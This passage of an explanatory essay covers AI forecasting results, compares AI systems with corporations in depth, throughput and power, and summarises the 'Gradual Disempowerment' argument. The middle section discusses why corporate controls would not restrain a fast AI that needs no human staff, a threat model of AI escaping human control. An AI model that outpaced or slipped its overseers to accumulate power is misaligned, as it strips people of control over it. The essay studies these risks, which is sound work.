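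The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions. A comment on the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, noted that the benchmark compares one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. Since the median is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members, a model that matches it is probably more accurate than most of them too.

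Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete individually against people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a cup in which a bot came third, behind two people. In September 2026, bots took the top two places, according to AFP.

### Depth, throughput and power

The limits of organizations are a poor guide to how deeply AI will be able to think. A firm gains depth mainly by combining insights its members are able to have, and it has to work with the people it can hire, whereas AI developers can train a better mind.

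Firms and states are a better guide to throughput. A company that runs thousands of AI agents still has to divide the work, define interfaces and join the parts, as NASA did for Apollo. Such a company should gain a great deal on work that divides easily, such as testing software, and much less where each step depends on the one before. Agents are faster and cheaper to copy than people, so the gains should be larger than a human organization's but follow a similar pattern.

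The precedent is strongest for power, which can grow without any gain in intelligence. Kuipers points out that a corporation has no fixed lifespan. Wealth that grows by 3% a year roughly triples over a 40-year career but grows about 370-fold over 200 years. A corporation that survives and reinvests can become far richer than any person, even if it never produces an idea that its employees could not have had.

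People have more or less controlled powerful corporations, but this does not show that they could control a powerful AI. Miles attributes much of that control to the fact that corporations usually react slowly enough for even governments to keep up. Yudkowsky adds that every corporation faces rivals and governments of similar ability, and that courts can punish its managers personally. Corporations also consist of people, who would refuse to carry out a plan that killed them. None of this would restrain an AI that was faster than its rivals and did not need human staff.

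The comparison can still help us study control. The commenter who criticized the efficiency test thought that many methods for making AI serve human values would also apply to organizations, and that an idealized corporation was a better starting point for thinking about AI than an idealized human.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI never thought more deeply than a capable human. In their view, economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and governments would depend less on their citizens' cooperation.

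Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike would threaten most of that revenue, so the government has a strong reason to keep workers reasonably content. If machines did most of the work and wage taxes provided only 10%, the same strike would hardly matter. Citizens would still have votes, but companies run by AI could spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, so citizens who lost economic influence could lose political influence too.

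Each step in this argument requires only machines that are competent and cheap. No firm or agency would have to outwit anyone, and every manager who replaced an employee with a machine might be making a sensible decision. The institutions could become less intelligent in some respects, as long as they cost less to run.

The argument assumes that people will not act while they still have influence. They could, for example, tax AI companies heavily and share the proceeds. States that live on oil revenue are a partial test, because they too can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Several are repressive, but Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one. However, Norway's government still needs its citizens to work, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with states that would not need their citizens' labor.
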